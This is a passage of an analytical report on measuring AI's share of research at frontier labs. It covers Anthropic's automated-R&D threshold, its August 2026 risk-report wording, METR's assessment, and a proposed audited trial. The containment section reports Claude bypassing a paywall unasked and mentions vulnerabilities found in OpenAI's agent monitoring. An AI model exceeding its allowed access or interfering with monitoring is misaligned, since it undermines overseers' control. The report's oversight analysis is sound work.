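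Companies also need to hire and keep researchers. Researchers who expect an agent to take over their job within a year have a reason to look for other work or turn down an offer. One Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor behind the company's speed-up, according to Brinsa. If that is right, telling researchers that they are dispensable could slow the company down. Outsiders can't easily tell whether this risk affects what companies publish.

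Patent law gives a company that wants to patent an AI agent's work a more specific reason to overstate the researcher's part in it. A US appeals court ruled in 2022 that only a human can be an inventor. Under guidance that the US patent office issued in November 2025, AI is a tool, however much it contributed, and a person must have conceived the invention, which means forming a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working invention. Someone who gave an agent a general goal and later recognised that its answer worked may not pass that test.

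The incentive is limited because companies keep many training methods secret instead of patenting them. When a company does apply for a patent, outsiders can test its claims unusually directly by comparing how it describes the human role in the application and in the announcement of the same result.

### How safety thresholds create pressure

Anthropic's current policy took effect on 8 July 2026. It counts the threshold for automated AI R&D as met if either of two conditions holds:

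- Its models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at no more than five times the cost.
- There is "dramatic acceleration", which means that the company must "observe or expect double the rate of progress" in AI capabilities overall.

For the second condition, the company has to compare progress with two rates from before AI contributed significantly: the rate it would have expected, and the fastest rate it sustained over at least three model generations. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or computing power, caused a substantial part of the doubling. Finally, the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

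The first condition is about removing all the researchers, while the second could hold at a company that would come to a halt without them. Bot Mutiny reports that METR found AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, so Anthropic is much closer to meeting the second condition than the first. A company in that position can stay below the threshold by crediting more of the speed-up to its researchers or its new chips.

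The policy gives an example of the pace of progress doubling. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold. Two years of progress in one would be an 81-fold gain. If computing power still grew only threefold, algorithmic efficiency would have to grow 27-fold, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress.

Reasonable choices of method can put the same company above or below the threshold. Models that gain 29 benchmark points a year are improving 2.1 times as fast as before if the earlier rate was 14 points, and 1.8 times as fast if it was 16. An analyst who prefers one answer can find a defensible baseline for it without inventing data. The pressure to do this is strongest near the threshold, where a small change in method can change the answer.

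The pressure also depends on what happens after a company crosses a threshold. Anthropic used to promise to stop training a model that reached one unless it could be certain that the AI would be safe. Semafor reports that it dropped the pledge in February 2026, and one executive said unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post giving an Anthropic author's personal views, points out that the company had always been able to revise the policy.

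Under the new policy, Anthropic will delay development as needed if it crosses the threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. Otherwise, one of the main consequences is that at least one external reviewer must see a nearly complete version of any risk report that covers a model past the threshold and leaves out information readers need to judge the risk. Outside review protects the public less than a pause would, but it also gives the company less reason to deny crossing the threshold.

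A weakness of the review requirement is that it takes effect only after Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the threshold. A company that wrongly estimates its speed-up at 1.9 can avoid compulsory review of that estimate. Anthropic also both writes and interprets the threshold. It described its April rewording as a clarification that did not significantly change the policy's substance, and the August risk report has a section on a further update.

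The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework set different thresholds. It rated a model "High" if it helped as much as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. It reserved "Critical" for fully automated research. The evidence for that could be either a superhuman research agent or a pace of progress, sustained for several months, that produced a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. At that level, OpenAI had to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. A company that AI had made three times as fast would be past Anthropic's threshold but well short of the fivefold speed-up in OpenAI's definition of "Critical". The two companies could therefore differ on whether they had crossed a threshold even if AI contributed equally to both.

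### The August 2026 risk report

Anthropic's August risk report shows how much one sentence's wording can matter near a threshold. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, said this was more likely to be too high than too low, and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

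METR, which saw the private version, suggested that describing the speed-up as roughly 2 would have been more informative than describing it as less than 2. In its November review, METR judged that the mid-July models posed low risk but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Going by Anthropic's estimate, its public statement was probably true, but it didn't mention the substantial chance that it was false. If the best estimate were 1.95, with a 95% range from 1.3 to 3, the chance that the true figure was above 2 would be about 45%. Anthropic believed its estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, which would reduce that chance, but probably not enough for a regulator to ignore it.

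The public version did express some doubt, and as a whole it was less reassuring than the one sentence. SiliconANGLE quotes the company as writing "we are less confident in this assessment" than before. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company also disclosed an unreleased model that appeared stronger than its best public one, and raised the estimated risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low".

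Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the scaling policy, wrote in November that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He said that AI was speeding up research but that it was "hard to say exactly how much". Anthropic took a similar position in its S-1, writing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, which implies that it did not think it had already done so. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its assessment, concluded from the published version that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

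METR's estimate of about 2 doesn't settle that disagreement. It covers progress on well-specified tasks, compared with the average pace from March 2024 to October 2025, whereas the policy refers to capabilities overall and to the fastest pace the company had sustained before. The estimate is also for October, when Anthropic had newer models, so it can't show that the August sentence was wrong at the time.

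### Do the public claims conflict?

Public statements since June have made AI's part in research sound very different from one month to the next:

| Date (2026) | Statement | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| June | Claude writes over 80% of Anthropic's merged code | Share of one kind of work |
| June | Anthropic's staff merge eight times as much code per person | Quantity of code |
| August | AI speeds up Anthropic's research by less than a factor of 2 | Pace of progress |
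| August | OpenAI's median researcher uses over $600 of computing a day to run agents | Spending on AI work |
| October | Anthropic's staff feel about 12 times as fast with the best internal model | Opinions about their own work |
| November | Anthropic's models improve about twice as fast as before | Growth in capabilities on well-specified tasks |

These can all be true. Anthropic warns in its policy that doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double the rate of progress, and Cotra roughly calculates that doubling progress might take a tenfold gain in productivity. In June, Anthropic also warned against reading the code figure as a productivity gain, and added that it doesn't reward people for how many lines they write.

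None of the six figures measures the human contribution. The June and August documents don't contradict each other, though they would seem to if a reader took the June figures to mean that people hardly matter and the August sentence to mean that they still matter a great deal.

Companies can still mislead with accurate figures by choosing a different quantity for each audience. They may tell customers about the 80% and regulators about the factor below 2. The simplest check is to see whether a document gives both kinds of figure, and to ask whether the company would have chosen the same one for a different audience.

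### Telling bias from motive

A company's statement is biased if it overstates or understates the best estimate the company had. Readers can establish bias by comparing documents, but to establish a motive they need evidence of why the company's statement differed from its estimate, which is much harder to get.

The August sentence is evidence of bias because it was firmer and more reassuring than the private estimate behind it. The February risk report also leaned towards reassurance by counting a missing survey answer as a no. METR (2026) found the report's evidence inadequate but agreed with its conclusion, so an argument can be biased and its conclusion still correct.

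Two examples do not establish a pattern. If a company's errors were equally likely to lean either way, two would both lean towards reassurance a quarter of the time. Nine or more out of ten would do so only about 1% of the time, so chance would be a poor explanation for that result. The sample must also include errors in the other direction, which people looking for reassuring ones may overlook.

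Several motives could explain the August wording. The writers may have wanted to stay below the threshold, to give the public a simple sentence, or to answer the policy's yes-or-no question with a yes or no. Protecting trade secrets is a weaker explanation, because a competitor would learn very little about how to speed up research from an admission that a figure might be above 2.

These explanations predict different behaviour once the estimate passes 2. Writers who prefer clear answers would report that the company has crossed the threshold, while writers who want to avoid crossing it would find new reasons for doubt or change the definition. Anthropic's next few risk reports may show which explanation is right.

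Anthropic's treatment of METR is evidence against a determined attempt to hide the estimate. Anthropic gave METR the private version, and METR published its objection to the public wording even though Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information. This doesn't rule out a milder motive, such as a preference for the more comfortable of two defensible sentences, which people can act on without noticing.

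### Liability, staff and outside review

The law makes some exaggerations risky. Investors can sue over a materially false or misleading statement in an S-1 without proving that the company meant to deceive them. This discourages a company from overstating its automation or omitting that it may be about to cross a safety threshold. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. The August sentence would be hard to challenge under that law because the company's central estimate supported it.

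Employees can compare what their company publishes with what they see at work. Anthropic's policy commits the company to sharing the unredacted risk report with at least 200 employees and a minimally redacted version with all staff who have regular clearance. Employees can report violations anonymously, and the company promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns in public. SB 53 also protects certain employees who report serious dangers to the authorities. These protections work better for exposing hidden facts than for challenging wording, because few people would risk a career over the difference between "less than 2" and "roughly 2".

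Outside reviewers can raise such points at less personal risk, but their freedom depends on the terms they accept. For a September evaluation of the model Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) drafted the summary, Anthropic could then edit it, and METR approved the final text. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an agreement that let Anthropic veto publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Still, when a developer can veto publication, readers can't assume that the published reviews are typical of all those written.

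The terms were better for the November assessment of Anthropic's acceleration. METR had sole control over its methods and conclusions and could disclose where redactions mattered. But Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. It told METR it was removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic also narrowed the review's scope by dropping a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion.

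Redaction was less of a problem in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Except where noted, the companies withheld nothing important to the report's conclusions. The report was about the danger of AI agents going rogue inside companies, and details about that may be less useful to competitors than details of how to speed up research.

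Some secrecy is reasonable. Chan and colleagues accept that commercial sensitivity may justify sharing certain metrics only with auditors or key government officials. They name four that suit confidential reporting to governments:

- the use of AI in high-stakes decisions
- incidents in which AI systems subvert the research process
- the division of computing power between activities
- the capital share of research spending

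The last two show most directly why a company might object. A competitor that learned how much computing power went to each kind of experiment could infer which methods looked promising. Chan and colleagues suggest that the confidential reports could be industry-wide aggregates, which would reveal less about any one company. But when there are few companies, a leaked aggregate still reveals a lot. For example, if three companies' capital shares average 70%, a company that learns this average and has a capital share of 60% can work out that the other two average 75%.

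### The interests of evaluators, employees and critics

Evaluators have interests of their own. METR took no payment for the November assessment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Anthropic's policy rules out reviewers with a financial interest in the company, but even unpaid evaluators depend on companies for data.

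Evaluators may also gain from a dramatic result. The finding that Anthropic's progress had doubled made national news the day it came out (Scripps News, *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026). A finding of no change would probably have attracted less attention. However, Mowshowitz notes that METR's staff had not expected substantial acceleration, so they did not simply find what they were looking for.

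Employees who own shares benefit if the company appears to be ahead, and many take pride in the tools they build. The twelvefold speed-up comes from informal polls on the company's Slack, in which staff voted with emoji reactions. Colleagues can see these votes, so early answers may influence later ones, and someone who gets little help from AI may prefer not to say so. METR treated the result as very loose evidence. In interviews, staff disagreed about how much of the acceleration came from AI.

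Critics also gain from particular answers. Sacks invests in technology companies, which often benefit from lighter regulation. Writers who warn about AI attract readers when it looks more dangerous, as do writers who think companies exaggerate when agents fail. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz credits the company with voluntarily disclosing alarming information, but acknowledges that it might have left out the worst. After METR's assessment, he urged Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the evidence the public can't see.

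A source's past results give some indication of how much its interests affect its findings. In 2025 METR published the trial in which AI slowed developers down, and people who doubted AI's usefulness cited the result widely. One might have expected METR to exaggerate what AI can do, because it studies whether AI could cause catastrophes.

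## Running the measurement inside a company so that outsiders can trust it

A frontier AI developer has the projects, agents and computing power to measure what its researchers add, but it has a stake in the answer. To make the result credible, the company has to give up control over the choices that could bias the result and let an outsider check that it has done so.

The most suitable experiment splits each live project into two branches, one run by the team and one by AI alone. Twenty such pairs are about enough to detect a loss of ten points out of 100, and the trial would take about three months.

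### From the plan to publication

| Weeks | Step | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Write the plan and list all eligible projects | The company |
| 3 | Check the list and register the plan | An outside auditor |
| 4 | Draw 20 projects at random, then copy them | The auditor draws, the company copies |
| 5–8 | Run both branches of each project | The usual teams, and agents alone |
| 9–10 | Grade all 40 results | Outside specialists who don't know which branch is which |
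| 11 | Match grades to branches and run the registered analysis | The auditor |
| 12 | Publish | The auditor and the company |

The plan should state which people will be absent and for how long, what the graders will score, how the auditor will calculate the result, and how to treat a branch that somebody stops. Otherwise the company could measure several outcomes and report the most convenient one. Even if people made no difference, testing five independent outcomes would give a 23% chance (1 − 0.95⁵) that at least one looked statistically significant at the 5% level.

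If a plan describes secret projects, the company can publish it later. For now, it gives the auditor the full file and publishes only the file's hash, a short string computed by a standard program. Changing one letter of the plan would change the hash, so nobody can edit the plan unnoticed. The auditor should also publish how many plans the company has registered. Otherwise, the company could register ten and reveal only the one that worked out best.

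A company could easily bias the trial by leaving projects off the list, so the auditor should compare the list with the company's computing bill. If the listed projects account for only 60% of research computing, the company has to explain the other 40%. The auditor then numbers the projects and selects some using a public random number, such as the result of a national lottery held after registration. Each selected project goes into both arms, so nobody has to assign projects to one or the other.

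The auditor should choose graders who have no financial stake in the company, and the company should pay them in advance so that their fee can't depend on the result.

During the trial, the company should log every message, file change, restart and login by a person in the AI-only branches. Chan and colleagues point out that agents' work can be easier to audit than people's because agents leave such extensive records. They add that continuous monitoring is feasible for agents but neither practical nor socially acceptable for people. In the team's branch, the company needs to record only the hours worked and the models and computing used.

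The auditor should examine all 20 AI-only logs. If staff had secretly helped in four of the branches, an auditor who checked five logs at random would have a 28% chance of missing all four. Checking ten would reduce that chance to 4%.

Whatever the result, the company and the auditor should publish:

- the number of eligible, selected and withdrawn projects
- both scores for each pair, without the project's name
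- the average difference and its confidence interval
- every human intervention and every departure from the plan
- the models used and the total cost

The auditor also needs to see the project list, the logs, the graders' original sheets and the analysis code, and to interview staff without their managers present. If the company misses the publication date in the plan, the auditor should be free to publish the figures independently.

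### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic found that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. It also shows how much access a developer has been willing to give. According to Bot Mutiny, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working there from 12 August to 29 October 2026, or roughly 1,100 hours. They interviewed about fifteen employees. METR took no payment apart from free tokens.

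According to a METR passage that Mowshowitz quotes, the evaluators saw internal data that included metrics on pretraining and reinforcement learning, training compute in each area, benchmark scores for internal models, analyses of how much AI speeds up the work, and forecasts for a future model. Brinsa considers the date each model became available to most employees one of the most useful facts in the assessment, because a model can help with research long before the public hears of it.

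METR got more access than it expected, but Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR did not request or receive use of the unreleased models. An evaluator with this access can study what happened while people and AI worked together, but can't run a project with the AI alone.

METR disclosed Anthropic's redactions at the top of its report and told readers that most of its most informative evidence was missing. A table further down lists the important evidence METR could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to keep secret.

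Readers can still check part of the work by refitting the published benchmark scores, as dprkay did, to see how much the estimate changes under other assumptions. They also know who did the work and on what terms, which planned check Anthropic dropped, and that the team was not unanimous. But they can't check METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI because, as Cotra notes, those reasons are redacted.

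This is a serious gap because, as METR acknowledges, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another careful evaluator could have reached a different conclusion from the same data. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argued in September that outsiders may have to trust evaluators not to lie, but should not have to trust their judgment on hard scientific questions. If evaluators publish their evidence, outsiders can also tell which evaluators are competent, and a company gains less from choosing a friendly one. Cotra accepts that trade secrets and limited time rule out perfect transparency, but the November assessment fell well short of this ideal.

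A registered trial would be easier for outsiders to trust, even if every project stayed secret. Its main result is an average difference between scores, and the registered plan specifies in advance how to calculate it. The result therefore depends much less on how the auditor interprets the evidence.

Anthropic's terms for outside reviewers have also improved. The reviewers of the misalignment section of its August risk report worked only from the internal version, and Jurkovic and colleagues expected the terms of later reviews to differ. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had begun to give a METR team "employee-like access". 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026) reports that six people received company hardware, office space and almost the same access to tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and that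 Anthropic can't veto publication of their risk analysis. Anthropic can still require them to redact some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

The agreement for a trial should list the figures the company may not redact, and both sides should sign it before anyone knows the values of those figures. It should also have the auditor judge whether the redactions are justified. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers the February risk report, did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave out the non-public evidence behind its claims.

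### What 20 split projects would cost

Suppose each project has a team of three, the branches run for four weeks, and skilled work costs $150 an hour. The AI-only branch gets the same computing budget as the team's branch. At OpenAI's figure of $600 per researcher per day, running the agents for 20 working days would cost about $36,000. Experiments might cost another $64,000, for a total of $100,000 per branch.

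| Extra work or computing | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Handover notes, one day for each of 60 researchers | 480 | $72,000 |
| One person on watch day and night for 28 days | 672 | $100,800 |
| Three graders for each of 40 results, six hours each | 720 | $108,000 |
| Outside audit, as long as METR's assessment | 1,100 | $165,000 |
| Planning, and software to keep the branches apart | 800 | $120,000 |
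| Computing for 20 AI-only branches | – | $2,000,000 |
| Total | 3,772 | $2,565,800 |

The team's branch adds no cost because that work would have happened anyway. Computing makes up almost four fifths of the total, so the estimate depends mainly on the price of experiments. If experiments cost ten times as much, the trial would cost about $14 million. If the goal were to show that people add less than five points, instead of to detect a loss of ten, the trial would take about 60 pairs and $6.9 million at the original prices.

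The delay would be small. Each team loses a day writing notes, though it may find some of them useful later. If chips are scarce, the copies also take computing power from other projects. Suppose they use 5% of the company's research computing for four weeks. Under Greenblatt's formula, which has an exponent of 0.45 for computing power, the rest of the company's research would slow by about 2.3% and lose less than a day of progress.

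For a company that spends $2 billion a year on research, $2.6 million is about 0.13% of the budget. Cost alone is therefore a poor reason for a large developer not to run the trial, although a small one might reasonably start with something cheaper:

| Cheaper test | Assumptions | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey the 60 researchers about the loss without them | Half an hour each | $4,500 | They may all be wrong in the same direction |
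| Compare agents' progress over a company holiday with normal weeks | 80 hours of analysis | $12,000 | Covers only a short absence |
| Replace 100 choices of the next experiment with a model's choice and a random one | 200 extra experiments at $500, plus 100 hours | $115,000 | Covers only one stage of research |
| Give agents five finished, unpublished projects to do from the start | $100,000 of computing each, plus 180 hours of grading | $527,000 | Too few projects, and none that people abandoned |

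All four methods can use a registered plan and an outside auditor, but even with an audit, the survey would collect only opinions and a ten-day holiday wouldn't show what happens over a year. The survey is still worth running before the larger trial because it costs only $4,500 and the company could use the loss measured in the trial to correct later surveys.

### Practical obstacles

Anthropic said it made the redactions for competitive reasons, although McCandlish acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check, according to Brinsa. A split trial would reveal much less, since readers can judge 20 pairs of scores without knowing what any project was about. A competitor would still learn how well the company's agents work alone. If the company considers even that too valuable to share right away, the plan could require it to give the full results to a government immediately and to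 the public six months later.

No system for confidential reports of this kind seems close to existing. The four metrics that Chan and colleagues propose for confidential reporting don't include trials comparing people and AI. A government that wanted the results of such trials would have to ask for them specifically, and would need the auditor's report as well as the company's summary.

A developer may also have too few suitable projects. The projects can differ from one another, because the trial compares each with its own copy, but graders must be able to score them all on one scale. If a developer doesn't have 20, three companies could contribute seven each under the same plan. That would give a useful average for the three, though seven pairs would be too few to learn much about any one company.

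Researchers will also know that the trial is testing what happens without them. They may work unusually hard to prove that the company needs them, which would inflate the measured human contribution. The auditor could draw 40 projects, ask all 40 teams for handover notes, and copy only 20 without saying which. This would cost another $72,000 and prevent teams from making a special effort only on the copied projects. All 40 teams might still work harder than usual, so the auditor should compare their hours with those of the previous month.

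New models may arrive during the trial. In four weeks, leading models become about 24% more efficient at choosing experiments, at the rate Jaffe and Sherburn measured. Keeping the old model in both branches would make the comparison cleaner but would hold back the team's real work. Giving both branches the new model on the same day and logging the date is more practical. The result then describes the company as it works, but the auditor can't attribute it to a single model.

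### Containment and stopping rules

Taking people out of research also removes some of the people who would notice an agent doing something dangerous. Even routine work carries this risk. During an internal statistics project at Anthropic, Claude bypassed a paywall to collect vote counts from the US state of Georgia without being asked, Bot Mutiny reports. An AI-only branch therefore needs stricter limits than an ordinary project:

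- Agents work on a separate copy, with no access to the live internet, the company's products or the software that monitors them.
- They get only the permissions that the project needs, and these expire when the branch ends.
- A fixed limit on computing stops the branch automatically.
- Nothing from the branch enters a product or another model until people have reviewed it.

Agents can consult a stored copy of the research literature instead of the internet. The agents in the team's branch should work under the same limits, because otherwise the trial would partly measure the effect of the limits. Some work should stay out of the trial, including training the next frontier model and any change to the company's monitoring. The published result should make clear that it doesn't cover that work.

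A separate AI system and the person on watch should monitor every branch, with the power to stop agents but not to advise them. The company should test this system with staged violations before the trial starts. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research found vulnerabilities in OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents during a three-week exercise at the company. OpenAI says it has since patched the ones that affected production.

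The plan should require a branch to stop immediately if an agent tries to leave its environment, obtain extra permissions or interfere with monitoring. If the same serious problem appears in two branches, all 20 should pause until the company understands the cause. Because an oversensitive alarm would make the agents look worse than they are, the auditor should review each stop and publish the result both with and without the stopped branches.

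### What laws and proposals would require

State laws mostly cover safety plans and incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar rules for developers with annual revenue above $500 million but gives them 72 hours to report (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

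None of the three laws requires a developer to measure how much less research it would produce without its human researchers. An auditor in Illinois might look into a trial to measure this if the developer had promised one in its safety framework, but the developer doesn't have to make that promise.

Dario Amodei's proposal for federal legislation, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), comes closer. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside companies, and would let the government block risky training. Companies would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Evaluators inside the company could supervise a trial without people, though the proposal doesn't call for one. The waiting period would also let researchers keep the same models long enough to finish the four weeks of work and most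 of the grading.

Companies have made voluntary commitments too. Anthropic has signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes to track the share of AI R&D done by AI, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it divides its computing power, with outside evaluators monitoring the figures. These figures would be useful, but the share of R&D done by AI doesn't show how much would be lost without people.

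### Checking a published claim

Until a law or a company's own policy produces such a trial, readers will have to judge weaker evidence. These questions apply to any published figure for what people add:

- Which people were absent, from which stages, and for how long?
- Was the comparison between a mixed team and AI alone? A comparison of people with and without AI measures uplift.
- Who chose the projects, and how many did they leave out?
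- Did an outsider have the plan before the work began?
- How much human help did the AI-only arm receive, and did an outsider read the logs?
- Did the graders know which results came from AI alone?
- How wide is the confidence interval? A small trial that finds no difference can't rule out a large one.
- What did the company redact, and who decided whether that was justified?
- Which models did the trial use, and has the company replaced them since?
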